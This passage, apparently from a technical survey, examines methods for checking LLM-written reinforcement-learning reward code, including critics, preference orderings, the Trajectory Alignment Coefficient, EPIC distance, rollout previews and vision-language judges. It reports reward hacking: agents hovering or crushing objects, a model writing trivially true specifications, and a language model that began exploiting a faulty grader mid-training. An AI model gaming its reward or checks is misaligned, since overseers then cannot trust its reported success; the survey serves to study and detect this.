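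After training, another component, the Trajectory Analyzer, examines failed attempts and suggests changes for the next round.

Li and colleagues measured what the Critic and the Analyzer contributed on a task in which the agent searches for diamonds underground and has to avoid lava:

| Components | Success | Deaths | Escapes from lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer only | 35.1% | 58.2% | 30.4% |
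| Designer and Critic | 40.5% | 49.3% | 40.7% |
| Designer and Analyzer | 43.1% | 47.8% | 64.8% |
| All three | 45.2% | 45.2% | 70.0% |

The Critic added 5.4 percentage points to the success rate when it was the only check, but only 2.1 points when the Analyzer was also present. Presumably some errors that the Critic catches in the text also show up in the agent's behaviour. The Analyzer helped more, adding 8 points without the Critic and 4.7 with it. These figures come without any measure of variation between runs, so the 2.1-point difference in particular may not be reliable.

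The Critic's contribution looks more important when compared with a separate baseline, an agent trained only to imitate recorded play, which succeeded 38.9% of the time. Li and colleagues started reinforcement learning from such models, so training on the Designer's unreviewed rewards seems to have made the agent slightly worse, while training on reviewed rewards made it slightly better.

The Critic's prompt included the task description, but also an instruction that the Critic did not need to check whether the reward function met that description. The Critic mainly checked whether the program did what its comments described. The cube program would pass such a review because its comments are accurate.

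The reward for the diamond search went through three rounds of revision, even though each version would have gone through the Critic before training under the system's procedure. The agent first learned to move back and forth, so the Designer rewarded it for visiting new places. It then kept dying in lava, so the Designer added a penalty for having lava in view. The agent began looking up or down to avoid seeing the lava, which also stopped it from exploring. It learned to turn away from lava and carry on only after a further restriction on where it looked.

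A better prompt would have the critic describe the behaviour with the highest return, given the time limit and discount factor, and compare it with the task. A current model should easily do this calculation for the cube program. The model might also flag possible damage to the cube by the arm, since that takes only general knowledge about robots, but it could not determine whether the designer minds.

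Later systems use critics in other ways. RF-Agent (2025), which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes in its comparison, has a language model rate the design of each reward. The rating influences which designs the search explores next but does not block any of them from training. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) applies a critic to programs that choose actions in cooperative games, not to rewards. The critic approves or rewrites each program, and the paper says that separating writing from checking can reduce the number of bad programs that get through.

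*ExecuCritic* (2026) trains its critic on the mistakes that the code-writing model currently makes. The critic returns a written critique and a score between 0 and 1. This approach suits ordinary programming tasks, where hidden unit tests show almost immediately whether a solution works. For reward code, the equivalent of the test result is F(A(R)), the designer's score for the trained policy, so each example used to train the critic would require a training run.

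### When the same model writes the code and the checks

A critic from the same model that wrote the code may make the same mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that ten programs in a hundred contain a fault and the critic misses one fault in five. Two faulty programs get through if the critic's misses are unrelated to the causes of the faults, but all ten get through if every fault comes from an assumption that the critic also makes.

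Careless slips are probably closer to the first case. A model that writes "magma" once may well catch the error on a second reading, particularly if it is given a list of block names that includes "lava". This would explain how GPT-4 could usefully review its own work in Li and colleagues' experiment. The assumption that the robot should get a reward for closeness at every step is closer to the second case, because nothing would lead the critic to flag it.

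Tests have the same weakness, and it is worse if the model sees the code first. If a model wrongly calls the block "magma", its test will supply a dictionary containing "magma", and the faulty penalty will pass. Perez and colleagues include the finished reward function in the prompt for the tests, so the model can easily write tests that check what the code does rather than what it should do.

In general programming, *Re:Form* (2025) trained a model to write formal specifications of what given programs do, and rewarded specifications that a proof checker found consistent with the code. The model learned to write weak specifications that were trivially true. *Re:Form* therefore added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference version. The condition `r >= 0` is similarly weak, because the cube program satisfies it whatever the robot does. A new reward usually has no reference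 specification, so someone has to write the requirements from the task description, preferably before seeing the code.

Some systems also let a language model choose what to measure. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), one language-model agent proposes measures of good behaviour, and another writes the code that computes them and the function that ranks the candidates. The system tests this code on sampled data to make sure it is valid. But if neither agent accounts for the cube's condition, a policy that crushes cubes can still rank first.

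Asking the same model many times does not solve the problem either. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, have a model write K reward functions and give each term an uncertainty score:

U = 1 − (number of the K functions that contain a near-identical term) / K

Yang and colleagues treat a low uncertainty score as a sign of reliability, reasoning that a model answers more consistently when it understands the task. But a common mistake would also get a low score. The cube program's 1 − tanh(5 × distance) is a popular expression, and GPT-4 used it twice in the stacking reward described above. If all eight functions contained it, its uncertainty would be zero, and the robot could still earn more by hovering. Yang and colleagues also found that some high-uncertainty terms were new and useful, so their method spends extra effort on tuning them.

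An obvious precaution is to use a different model as the critic. Li and colleagues tested whether each of several language models could identify lava as the cause of failure in a single case and add a penalty for it. Mistral Medium, a smaller model, did better than GPT-4, which suggests that models differ in the faults they notice. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, Claude Sonnet 5 rated reward code that Claude Opus 5 had written, but the study did not test other pairings. No published experiment seems to have measured how many faults a model misses in its own reward code that a critic from another model family would catch.

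## Comparing how the code scores known behaviour

A reviewer can easily check how a new reward program scores behaviour that people have already judged, even when the reviewer cannot predict what an agent will do under that reward. The reviewer keeps a set of trajectories ranked from best to worst, runs the program on each one, adds up the rewards, and rejects the program if the totals do not match the ranking. This takes seconds and requires no training. The trajectories can come from earlier training runs, human demonstrations or hand-written scripts, as long as the records contain every variable that the program reads.

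Four trajectories are enough to test the cube program. Suppose the cube starts half a metre from the marker. In three of them, the arm moves the cube steadily to within 2 cm of the marker over the first 50 steps, which earns about 6 points of closeness reward. The table gives the total returns under the original program and the version with potential-based shaping.

| Trajectory | Original program | Potential-based version | Designer's view |
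|---|---|---|---|
| Intact cube placed at step 51 | 17 | 9.993 | Best |
| Cube held at 2 cm until step 200 | 74 | −0.007 | Failure |
| Cube left half a metre away | 1.3 | −0.007 | Failure |
| Crushed cube placed at step 51 | 17 | 9.993 | Worst |

The first two rows expose the hovering fault in the original program, which the unit tests missed. The potential-based version puts the first three rows in an acceptable order, so a reviewer who saw only those three would approve it. The fourth row shows that both programs give a crushed cube the same return as an intact one. To catch this, someone has to think of including a crushed cube, and whoever ranks the trajectories has to be able to see the damage. A simulator that treats the cube as a rigid body could not produce that row.

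### Eight sanity checks for rewards

Knox and colleagues built this kind of comparison into a list of eight checks, which they tried out on published rewards for self-driving cars:

1. Unsafe shaping: does the reward pay for a way of behaving, without a guarantee that this leaves the best policy unchanged?
2. Preference orderings: when people agree that one trajectory is better than another, do the returns agree too?
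3. Indifference points: how much risk does the reward make worthwhile, and would people accept that much?
4. Learnable loopholes: if trained policies keep misbehaving in the same way, does the reward pay them for it?
5. Missing attributes: does the reward leave out an outcome that matters?
6. Redundant attributes: do two terms measure the same outcome, as a collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty partly do?
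7. Trial-and-error design: did the designer tune the reward until one particular agent did well?
8. Incomplete specification: does the description leave out the discount factor, the length of a time step or the conditions that end an attempt?

Failing any of the first four checks shows a flaw in the reward, while failing any of the last four is only a warning. The second and third checks use known behaviour.

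The preference check requires that, for any two trajectories τ_A and τ_B,

τ_B is better than τ_A if and only if G(τ_B) > G(τ_A)

where G is the return. A single pair that breaks the rule proves that there is a flaw, though it does not show how serious the flaw is. Knox and colleagues chose a pair that leaves little room for argument. In one trajectory a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Nine of the ten publications that they studied most closely gave enough information to estimate both returns. In seven of the nine, the crash had the higher return.

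The third check adds probabilities. It takes a bad outcome τ_A, a safe default τ_B and a good outcome τ_C, and finds the probability p of the good outcome at which gambling and playing safe have equal value:

G(τ_B) = p·G(τ_C) + (1 − p)·G(τ_A)

Suppose a completed trip returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. If p is the probability of completing a trip without crashing, driving and staying parked have equal expected returns when 10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, so p = 5/6. The reward therefore favours driving as long as the car completes at least five trips for every crash. If a trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 km. The preference check would not have caught this, because a crash scores below staying parked. The designer would have to lower the crash return to about −100,000 to set the limit at one crash per 100,000 km.

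Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States crashes. Even under the strictest of the nine driving rewards, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as that and still count as acceptable. Real-world safety is the wrong standard for one of the nine, which came from a racing video game, but it does apply to the other eight.

One practical argument for lenient penalties is that an agent that crashes often at first may learn from a realistic penalty never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. They also calculated returns without discounting, although nearly all the papers discounted rewards in training. Leaving out the discount is reasonable for judging whether a reward specifies the task correctly. But a reviewer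 who wants to predict what an agent will learn should use the training discount, because it can determine whether an exploit like hovering earns a higher return than doing the task.

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found no other framework for validating driving rewards, but they objected that the eight checks are hard to carry out. For example, they considered it impractical to search for loopholes by hand in a domain as complex as driving. They called for automatic validation and suggested starting from existing tools that generate dangerous traffic scenarios. Their objection is weaker against the preference check, which found a serious flaw in seven rewards using two imagined drives and some arithmetic. But it does apply to finding the right pair of drives when the behaviour to test is less obvious than a crash, because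 a subtle exploit may not occur to anyone until an agent has found it.

### Screening candidates automatically

Once a search has trained one policy, it has trajectories to test the next reward on. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, used this in a system called CARD, whose screening step they named Trajectory Preference Evaluation. It works as follows:

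1. A language model writes one reward program. If the program does not run, the model writes another, with up to ten attempts.
2. A policy trains under this first program without any screening, because there are no trajectories yet. CARD then stores 100 trajectories, each marked as a success or a failure.
3. The model revises the program after reading statistics from the training run and details of the trajectories with the highest and lowest returns.
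4. CARD scores the stored trajectories with the revised program, divides each return by the length of the trajectory, and works out how often a success beats a failure.
5. If that share is above 0.8, a policy trains under the revised program and its trajectories join the store. If not, CARD skips the training and shows the model how often the order was right, along with two example trajectories.

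Step 4 is based on a stricter formal definition, in which a reward is "order-preserving" if every successful trajectory has a higher average reward per step than every failed one. The threshold of 0.8 relaxes this so that one odd trajectory does not rule out a useful reward.

Sun and colleagues divide each trajectory's total reward by its length because success often ends an attempt early, which lets a long failure collect more reward than a short success. But hovering collects more reward than success for the same reason, and training maximises the total, not the average. In the cube example, the hovering trajectory averages 74/200 = 0.37 per step and the successful one 17/51 = 0.33, so CARD's comparison would narrowly catch the fault. If the arm had brought the cube to 2 cm in 30 steps instead of 50, the averages would be 0.40 for hovering and 0.47 for success, and the program would pass.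 Yet the totals would be about 80 and 14, so hovering would have an even larger advantage in total reward than before.

The crushed cube would pass in either case. CARD bases its ranking on task success, and a crushed cube on the marker counts as a success. Success measures in real benchmarks can have the same gap. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a policy that scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force.

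On ten of 12 simulated manipulation tasks, CARD's rewards did at least as well as expert-written ones, and on three they did clearly better. CARD used about 14,000 tokens of language-model input and output per task, compared with about 663,000 for Eureka. Most of that difference comes from requesting fewer programs (three in total, compared with 96 for Eureka) rather than from the screen. An experiment on three of the 12 tasks gives better evidence for the screen. When Sun and colleagues removed the feedback from failed comparisons, performance could drop considerably. In a door-unlocking task, the model responded to that feedback by adding a large reward for success, and the success rate then rose sharply.

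When *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* re-ran CARD in 2026, CARD used about a tenth of the environment steps of the other methods and scored worse, though by less than the difference in training would suggest. CARD trains only one candidate per round, so it trained four policies per search while the others trained 40. The comparison therefore shows how a much smaller search affects scores, but it does not show whether the screen rejected the right programs. The screen depended on a success flag that only the Meta-World tasks supplied, so it passed every reward in the other group of tasks.

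The same study tried another check while developing its own method. Before training, each candidate had to give a scripted expert a higher return than a policy that acted at random. The check rejected none of the roughly 600 candidates. The cube program would pass too, since it gives 1.3 to an arm that never moves the cube and 17 to one that places it. Almost any sensible reward can separate an expert from random motion, so a useful set of trajectories needs to include some that come close to success and then go wrong.

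Two other systems get their comparisons from different sources. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which designs rewards for a racing game, has a vision-language model compare every pair of trained agents in each round and stores the verdicts. In later rounds it scores new programs by how well they agree with those verdicts, and trains agents only with the top few. Ranking the programs requires no fixed threshold, but some always go through to training, even if all of them are bad. *PROF* (2025) is for agents that must learn from recordings alone. It scores a reward program by how often the program rates expert trajectories above other recorded trajectories and above noisy copies of the expert ones, with a small tolerance because some of the other recordings may also be expert. Adding noise is an easy way to make near misses, but random noise on a good placement will probably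 produce a shaky placement rather than 150 steps of deliberate hovering.

### Measuring partial agreement

CARD's share of correctly ordered pairs works when every trajectory is either a success or a failure. For finer judgements, Muslimani and colleagues proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in 2025. It compares a person's ranking of trajectories with the ranking by return, using a standard measure of rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b:

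σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward order the same way, and Q is the number they order in opposite ways. X₀ counts the pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ counts the pairs tied only in the person's ranking. A value of 1 means full agreement, and −1 means a complete reversal. The person doesn't have to rank every pair, and nobody has to supply a correct reward to compare against.

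Muslimani and colleagues illustrate it with the driving returns used above: 10 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. They add a fourth option, a car that completes 90% of its trips and crashes on the other 10%. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward places it above staying parked. A person would probably rather leave the car parked than accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash. Of the six possible pairs, the two rankings agree on five and disagree on one, and there are no ties, so

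σ = (5 − 1) / √(6 × 6) ≈ 0.67

Lowering the crash return below −90 would bring the coefficient to 1. A ranking that includes gambles like this one therefore tests part of what the indifference check tests.

A high coefficient can also be misleading, as with the potential-based version of the cube program. For the first three trajectories in the table, the program and the designer agree on two pairs and both treat the two failures as equal, so σ = 1. Adding the crushed cube creates three more pairs. The program ranks it equal to the intact cube and above both failures, so P = 2, Q = 2 and σ falls to 0.

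People can rank only so many trajectories, so Muslimani and colleagues tested how closely coefficients from a small set match those from a large one. They used 54 reward functions in a version of the grid world with food and water, with trajectories from partly trained agents of low, medium and high ability. Coefficients from 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with those from 1,200. The correlation rose to 0.93 with 25 trajectories and 0.98 with 100. This suggests that a dozen varied trajectories can be enough to estimate the coefficient for a given pool of behaviour, at least in a small environment. Behaviour missing from the pool would not be reflected in the estimate, even if all 1,200 trajectories were used.

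The coefficient helped practitioners choose between finished rewards in a small user study, and a follow-up tested it with people writing their own. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could see the returns for 15 pairs of trajectories that an expert had ranked, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups are tiny and the standard errors are about 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

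Even with the coefficient, people adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. The same paper therefore automates the tuning. The coefficient itself jumps whenever a pair changes order, which makes it unsuitable for gradient-based training, so the paper introduces a smooth version called Soft-TAC. For each pair it takes

y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

where y is 1 if the person prefers the first trajectory and −1 if the second, and α sets how sharply the score responds to a difference in returns. Training raises the average of this over all pairs. On three simulated control tasks, rewards learned this way matched or beat those learned with the usual loss function. But once a reward has been fitted to a set of rankings, a high coefficient on that set is no longer independent evidence, and a reviewer would need fresh pairs to check it.

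In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (September 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill had Gemini 3 write rewards for pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and highway driving, then used the coefficient to compare them with a known correct reward on 500 trajectories. Giving the model an extremely detailed description of what the reward should capture often produced no better agreement than giving it no description, so the code still needs checking even when the specification is clear.

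Their alternative does not require recorded trajectories. One language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator, and together they list a few measurable features with a plausible range for each. The system then invents trajectories by picking a total for each feature from its range, asks the stakeholder which of two it prefers, and fits weights to the answers. Each pair differs in at most two features, to keep the question simple. The resulting rewards agreed with the correct reward more closely than rewards the model wrote directly. In the cube example, such a system could ask about a crushed cube even if no robot had yet crushed one, but only if the features included contact force or damage.

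### Distance from a reference reward

If a trusted reward already exists, a reviewer can compare the new program with it directly. Simply subtracting one from the other would be misleading, since two rewards can differ in scale or in potential-based shaping and still have the same best policies. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a measure called EPIC distance that ignores both differences. It first converts each reward R to a standard form:

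C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here s, a and s′ are a state, an action and the next state, and E averages over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. The extra terms inside the average cancel any shaping added to R. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

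Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising one reward instead of the other:

loss ≤ 16K · ‖R‖ · distance / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ measures the size of the reward used to judge the loss. K is large if the sample rarely includes transitions that either reward's best policy would make. If the sample leaves out any of those transitions, the bound fails. Even when the bound holds, it can be very loose. In a grid with 100 states and four actions, sampled evenly, K could be as high as 40,000. With γ = 0.99, the bound would then be 64 million times the product of ‖R‖ and the distance, so it would be informative only if the distance were tiny.

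The larger problem for a designer is that the comparison needs a reference, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing rewards from several methods with one another and trusting the largest cluster, though rewards that share a mistake would also cluster together.

They also found that EPIC distance predicted how well policies trained on learned rewards would do. This did not carry over to rewards written by language models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used the same measure and found near-zero correlations between a reward's distance from the benchmark's reward and the trained policy's score, though on individual tasks the correlation reached 0.4 in either direction. Typical distances on Meta-World were 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Further rounds of revision did not bring the rewards closer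 to the benchmark's. In 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten, even though the searches were finding better policies.

Part of the explanation may be that, when rewards are all roughly right, scores depend more on how easy each one is to learn from. The choice of transitions may also matter. The study sampled them from competent policies, but the guarantee also requires transitions that the new reward's own best policy would make. A competent arm passes through the last 2 cm before the marker without stopping, so its transitions contain almost no evidence about how a reward treats hovering there.

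## Previewing behaviour before full training

Stored trajectories can expose only the faults that someone thought to include. A rollout preview means running policies in the simulator and checking both their behaviour and the reward they earn. The policies can be existing ones, scripts written to cheat, or agents trained briefly under the new reward.

### Scoring policies that already exist

The easiest preview is to run a random policy, or policies left over from earlier training, and record each reward term separately. The reviewer only looks at which terms the reward comes from and doesn't have to judge which attempt is better, as they would when ranking stored trajectories.

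In the cube task, a random policy moves the arm about and probably never grips the cube. Over 200 steps it gets 1.3 from the closeness term and nothing from the success term. These totals can reveal some mistakes. If the simulator supplied the distance in centimetres, the closeness total would be practically zero. If the model had written 1 + tanh, the policy would get about 199 without moving the cube.

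A random policy can't reveal the hovering fault, because it never gets the cube to the place where hovering earns reward. The arm would have to find the cube, grip it, carry it 48 cm and hold it still. Even if the cube started out fixed in the gripper and moved 1 cm in a random direction at each step, most of these movements would cancel out. After 200 steps the cube would typically be about √200 ≈ 14 cm from where it started, and probably not in the direction of the marker. If it did come within 2 cm of the marker, it would soon drift away, and hovering earns reward only if the arm stays there.

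Whether an older policy reveals a fault in the reward depends on how it behaves. A policy that places the cube promptly gets about 6.7 from the closeness term and 10 from the success term, which looks fine. A policy that carries the cube to the marker but fails to let go gets about 74 from closeness and nothing from success, which reveals the fault. No existing policy will reveal the crushed cube through its reward terms.

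### Scripting the cheat

A reviewer can write a scripted policy that performs the bad behaviour they want to test, rather than rely on an old policy to show it. For the cube program, the script carries the cube to within 2 cm of the marker and holds it there until time runs out. Running the script shows whether the arm can hold the cube in that position, which the range calculation could not determine.

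A second script can place the cube using the arm's strongest grip. The script's reward will look normal, but if the simulator models damage, the reviewer can see whether the grip crushes the cube.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used scripts like these to test the rewards that ship with HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. Of 67 policies trained to walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the return that counts as success, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two scripted policies earned comparable rewards by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place. The scripts involved no training, so the fault had to be in the rewards, which people had written and other researchers were using as a standard.

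A language model could write policies that try to exploit the reward. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) describes a method called PromptPO, in which a model reads a reward function, writes a Python policy to maximise it, and revises the policy based on its returns. For a preview, the reviewer would want the model to pursue the reward and ignore the task. If the resulting policy earns more than an honest one, the reward has a fault. If it doesn't, the reviewer learns much less, because a better cheat may exist.

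### Training briefly under each candidate

A short training run can reveal an exploit that nobody imagined, but only if it lasts long enough. Under the cube program, an agent first learns to push the cube roughly the right way. Its closeness reward rises while its success rate stays at zero, which would also happen early on under a good reward. A reviewer can tell the two cases apart only once the agent can reliably bring the cube to the marker, by checking whether it then puts the cube down.

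The same problem arises when a language model is the agent. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model trained under a faulty grader produced mostly honest solutions at first. It began reasoning about an exploit around training step 103, and reward hacking became dominant roughly 60 steps later. A preview that stopped at step 100 would probably have looked reassuring.

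With several candidates, the designer also has to decide how to divide training time among them. In *ORSO*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024) treated this as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Their method keeps one policy per candidate reward, repeatedly picks one to train a little further, and measures it on the task itself. It used up to eight times less computing than training every candidate to the end. They warn that early results can mislead, since a greedy rule may settle on a reward that brings quick progress and then stalls. Their mathematical guarantee assumes that one candidate stays ahead of the others throughout training.

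Wu and colleagues tested how often one candidate reliably leads, using RHyVE, their method that copies a partly trained agent once for each candidate. They took copies at several points in training and varied how long each copy trained. They called a comparison reliable if the same candidate won at least 75% of repeated runs and the lower 95% confidence bound on its lead in the task measure was above 0.01. The table shows which candidate (A, B or C) won most often on the cabinet-opening task, and its share of the wins. Reliable comparisons are in bold.

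| Updates before copying | 50-update run | 100-update run | 200-update run | 400-update run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | A, 75% | A, 50% | A, 50% | A, 50% |
| 1,000 | B, 100% | C, 50% | **C, 100%** | **C, 100%** |
| 1,500 | **B, 75%** | **B, 100%** | C, 50% | **C, 100%** |
| 2,000 | B, 50% | B, 50% | C, 50% | C, 100% |

Only five of the 16 comparisons were reliable. None of those starting at 500 updates were, because the agent was still too weak. In the shortest run from that point, candidate A won 75% of the time, but its average lead was 0.00017, so the choice made almost no difference. The first reliable comparison started at 1,500 updates for runs of 50 or 100 updates, and at 1,000 for runs of 200 or 400.

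The table also shows that a reliable comparison can be misleading. At 1,500 updates, candidate B won reliably in the short runs and candidate C won reliably in the longest ones. Both results passed the test, so a pass shows that a result is repeatable at that run length but not that it will hold over full training. The agreement part of the test is also fairly weak. The shares are all multiples of 25%, which suggests four repeats per comparison. If so, one of three equally good candidates would win at least 75% of the repeats by chance a third of the time.

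On an easier task, balancing a ball, the first reliable comparison came after only 30 updates with runs of 50 or 400 updates, and after 300 updates with runs of 100 or 200. The ranking hardly mattered there, because every training schedule in the main comparison reached the maximum score. On a cube-stacking task, no agent achieved more than a trace of success, so there were no meaningful differences to rank.

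The best candidate also changed during training when language models had written the rewards. Wu and colleagues report that it changed at rates of 87.5% and 50% in two such sets of rewards for the cabinet task. This is a problem for anything that relies on an early leader, including ORSO's guarantee.

The method is practical only for short lists of candidates, because the computation it needs grows with the number of candidates, the number of points at which the agent is copied and the length of each run. On the cabinet task, comparing three candidates took about 29 minutes and comparing ten took 98. The short runs on that task always identified the best of three or five candidates, but identified the best of ten only half the time. On a simple pole-balancing task, they identified the best of three half the time and never the best of five or ten. These rates seem to come from very few trials.

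For the cube program, a reviewer would need to start with an agent that can already carry the cube to the marker. If this agent were trained further under the original program, it would probably start to hover and succeed less often. The potential-based version would give it no incentive to hover. But if the task measure counts a crushed cube as a success, the comparison will not reveal that fault in either version.

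### What people can see in a video

Someone has to judge the behaviour a preview produces, usually from video. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested how well this kind of judging works, using trained policies from its reward searches rather than previews. Two of its authors watched 257 clips without knowing which method produced each one. They rated completion (whether the robot achieved the task) and naturalness (whether it did so in the way they expected), each on a five-point scale.

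On clips that both had seen, the rank correlation between their ratings was 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness. The table compares the completion ratings with each benchmark's own score for the same clip, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Clips | Correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (a robot arm at a table) | 79 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
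| MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 41 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax (an arm caring for a patient) | 70 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two lowest correlations have different explanations. On Assistax, the raters were too generous. They could see the arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but from that distance they often could not tell whether the tool was touching the skin, and the benchmark used information that they lacked. On HumanoidBench, the raters were much harsher than the benchmark, which rewarded upright, forward-moving behaviour that they did not consider walking or crawling. They gave the lowest possible score in 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings. A low correlation is therefore not always evidence against judging behaviour by watching it. The Assistax correlation is also very uncertain, with a 95%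 interval from 0 to 0.76.

A viewer can miss excessive force, as the policy that scratched a patient's itch shows. It applied more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy still earned at least 75% of the reference reward, which includes terms for contact force, but did poorly on a separate Assistax reward meant to reflect human preferences. Adding force to the cube program's inputs would therefore not be enough. The penalty for force would also have to outweigh whatever the robot gains by squeezing.

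### Vision-language models as viewers

A search that trains dozens of policies produces more video than people want to watch, so several systems have a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, review it instead. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 split each task into subtasks, write candidate rewards and then judge the trained policies. For each subtask, the model received images from the attempt and the value of every reward term at each step. It gave a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 with an explanation, which guided the next revision.

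In one task, a humanoid had to push a package to a goal with both hands. An early policy had a perfect success rate, but it moved the package by leaning on it with its torso. The model detected the lean and cited the low values of the hand-contact term as evidence (0.14 at step 35 and 0.25 at step 40). The revised reward gave credit for moving the package only while both hands were touching it.

Across four humanoid tasks, policies from this system scored 0.70 for following the instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka's, although Eureka's succeeded more often (52% against 42%). On two tasks chosen for closer study, adding trajectory analysis to a Eureka-style search raised the instruction score from 0.35 to 0.82. But another vision-language model, GPT-4.1, gave all of these instruction scores, so a fault that both models miss would not lower them. The system also fully trains a policy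 on every candidate reward, which Lee and colleagues list as a limitation. The same kind of judge could watch a short trial run instead, but the policy might still be too weak to show the fault.

Other tests of how well these models judge videos are less encouraging. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) asked four models to sort videos of a robot picking up objects in clutter into success or one of four kinds of failure. The best model averaged 52% across three robot policies, and no model exceeded about 63% on any single policy. Models often reported contact when the gripper had touched nothing, and Gemini 3.1 did so more than half the time.

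Judging only whether a robot succeeded or failed is easier. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 judged 100 real robot clips from 32 frames each and agreed with the human label on 78. It passed about five of the 50 failures and rejected about 17 of the 50 successes. A reviewer who mainly wants to avoid approving bad behaviour might accept that many wrongly rejected successes, provided that the failures can be recognised by sight.

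A viewer may not notice that an object is hovering above its target rather than resting on it. In an example from *RoboReward* (2026), a robot had to put a toy monkey on a towel. The monkey was still in the air above the towel in the final frame, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model made for robotics, gave the attempt full marks. A cube held 2 cm from its marker could easily fool a viewer in the same way.

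Claude Opus 5, the judge in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, matched the human raters on poor policies. On good policies, its average distance from the benchmark score nearly doubled to about 0.42, while the human raters stayed near 0.23. It also scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome that mattered. People noticed this when they watched the clips, and the team rendered them again. The human raters could mark a clip as impossible to judge, and did so 13 times. A model judge should probably have the same option.

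### What a preview should print

Some of these errors come from weak perception and may shrink as models improve, but others come from what the video leaves out. The judge in that study saw 20 evenly spaced frames per attempt. In the cube task, this would be one frame every ten steps, so a hard squeeze lasting three steps would fall between frames about 70% of the time. *Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models* (2026) warns of the same gap and adds that such scores measure whether a video looks plausible, not whether the physics is right. Even a complete video doesn't show force, because a rigid simulated cube looks the same however hard the arm squeezes it.

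The preview should therefore print the quantities that decide whether the behaviour is acceptable, measured at every simulation step:

- the total from each reward term, with the training discount applied if there is one;
- whether success or the time limit ended the attempt;
- how long the agent stayed close to the goal without finishing;
- which parts touched, and the peak force between them;
- speed, if the task depends on it;
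- the designer's own measure of success, computed separately from the reward.

For the cube program, suppose that the cube breaks at 40 newtons. The printout might look like this:

| Policy | Closeness total | Success total | Steps within 5 cm | Ended by | Peak grip force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | Time limit | 0 N |
| Gentle placement | 6.7 | 10 | 4 | Success | 10 N |
| Hovering script | 74 | 0 | 153 | Time limit | 10 N |
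| Hard-grip script | 6.7 | 10 | 4 | Success | 80 N |

A reviewer can spot the hovering script from its closeness total, but needs the last column to tell the hard grip from the gentle one. Printing only the reward terms, as in the package example, would not have shown the difference, because the program has no term for force. The column is useful only if the simulator calculates contact forces realistically and the reviewer knows that the limit is 40 newtons.

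## Human criticism in plain language

Someone who watches a preview and dislikes what the robot does may have no idea which line of the reward code to change. Several systems let that person describe the problem in ordinary words and leave the programming to a language model. The cycle has four steps:

1. A policy trains under the current reward code.
2. A person writes down what is wrong.
3. The language model receives the comment, usually with the current program, and writes a new version.
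4. A policy trains under the new version, and the person comments again.

"Human review" at step 2 can mean reading the code or watching what the current version produced, and only watching requires a trained policy. Nearly all the comments in the experiments below came from watching.

### Two rounds of comments on a stacking task

Xie and colleagues give two reasons why a first draft may need comments. First, the instruction may leave something out. A user who wants a cabinet open may not say whether the robot should pull the handle or the edge of the door, although pulling the edge is more likely to cause damage. Second, the task may be too hard to learn as stated. "Clean up the desk" gives an agent less guidance than an instruction to pick up the items and put them in the drawer.

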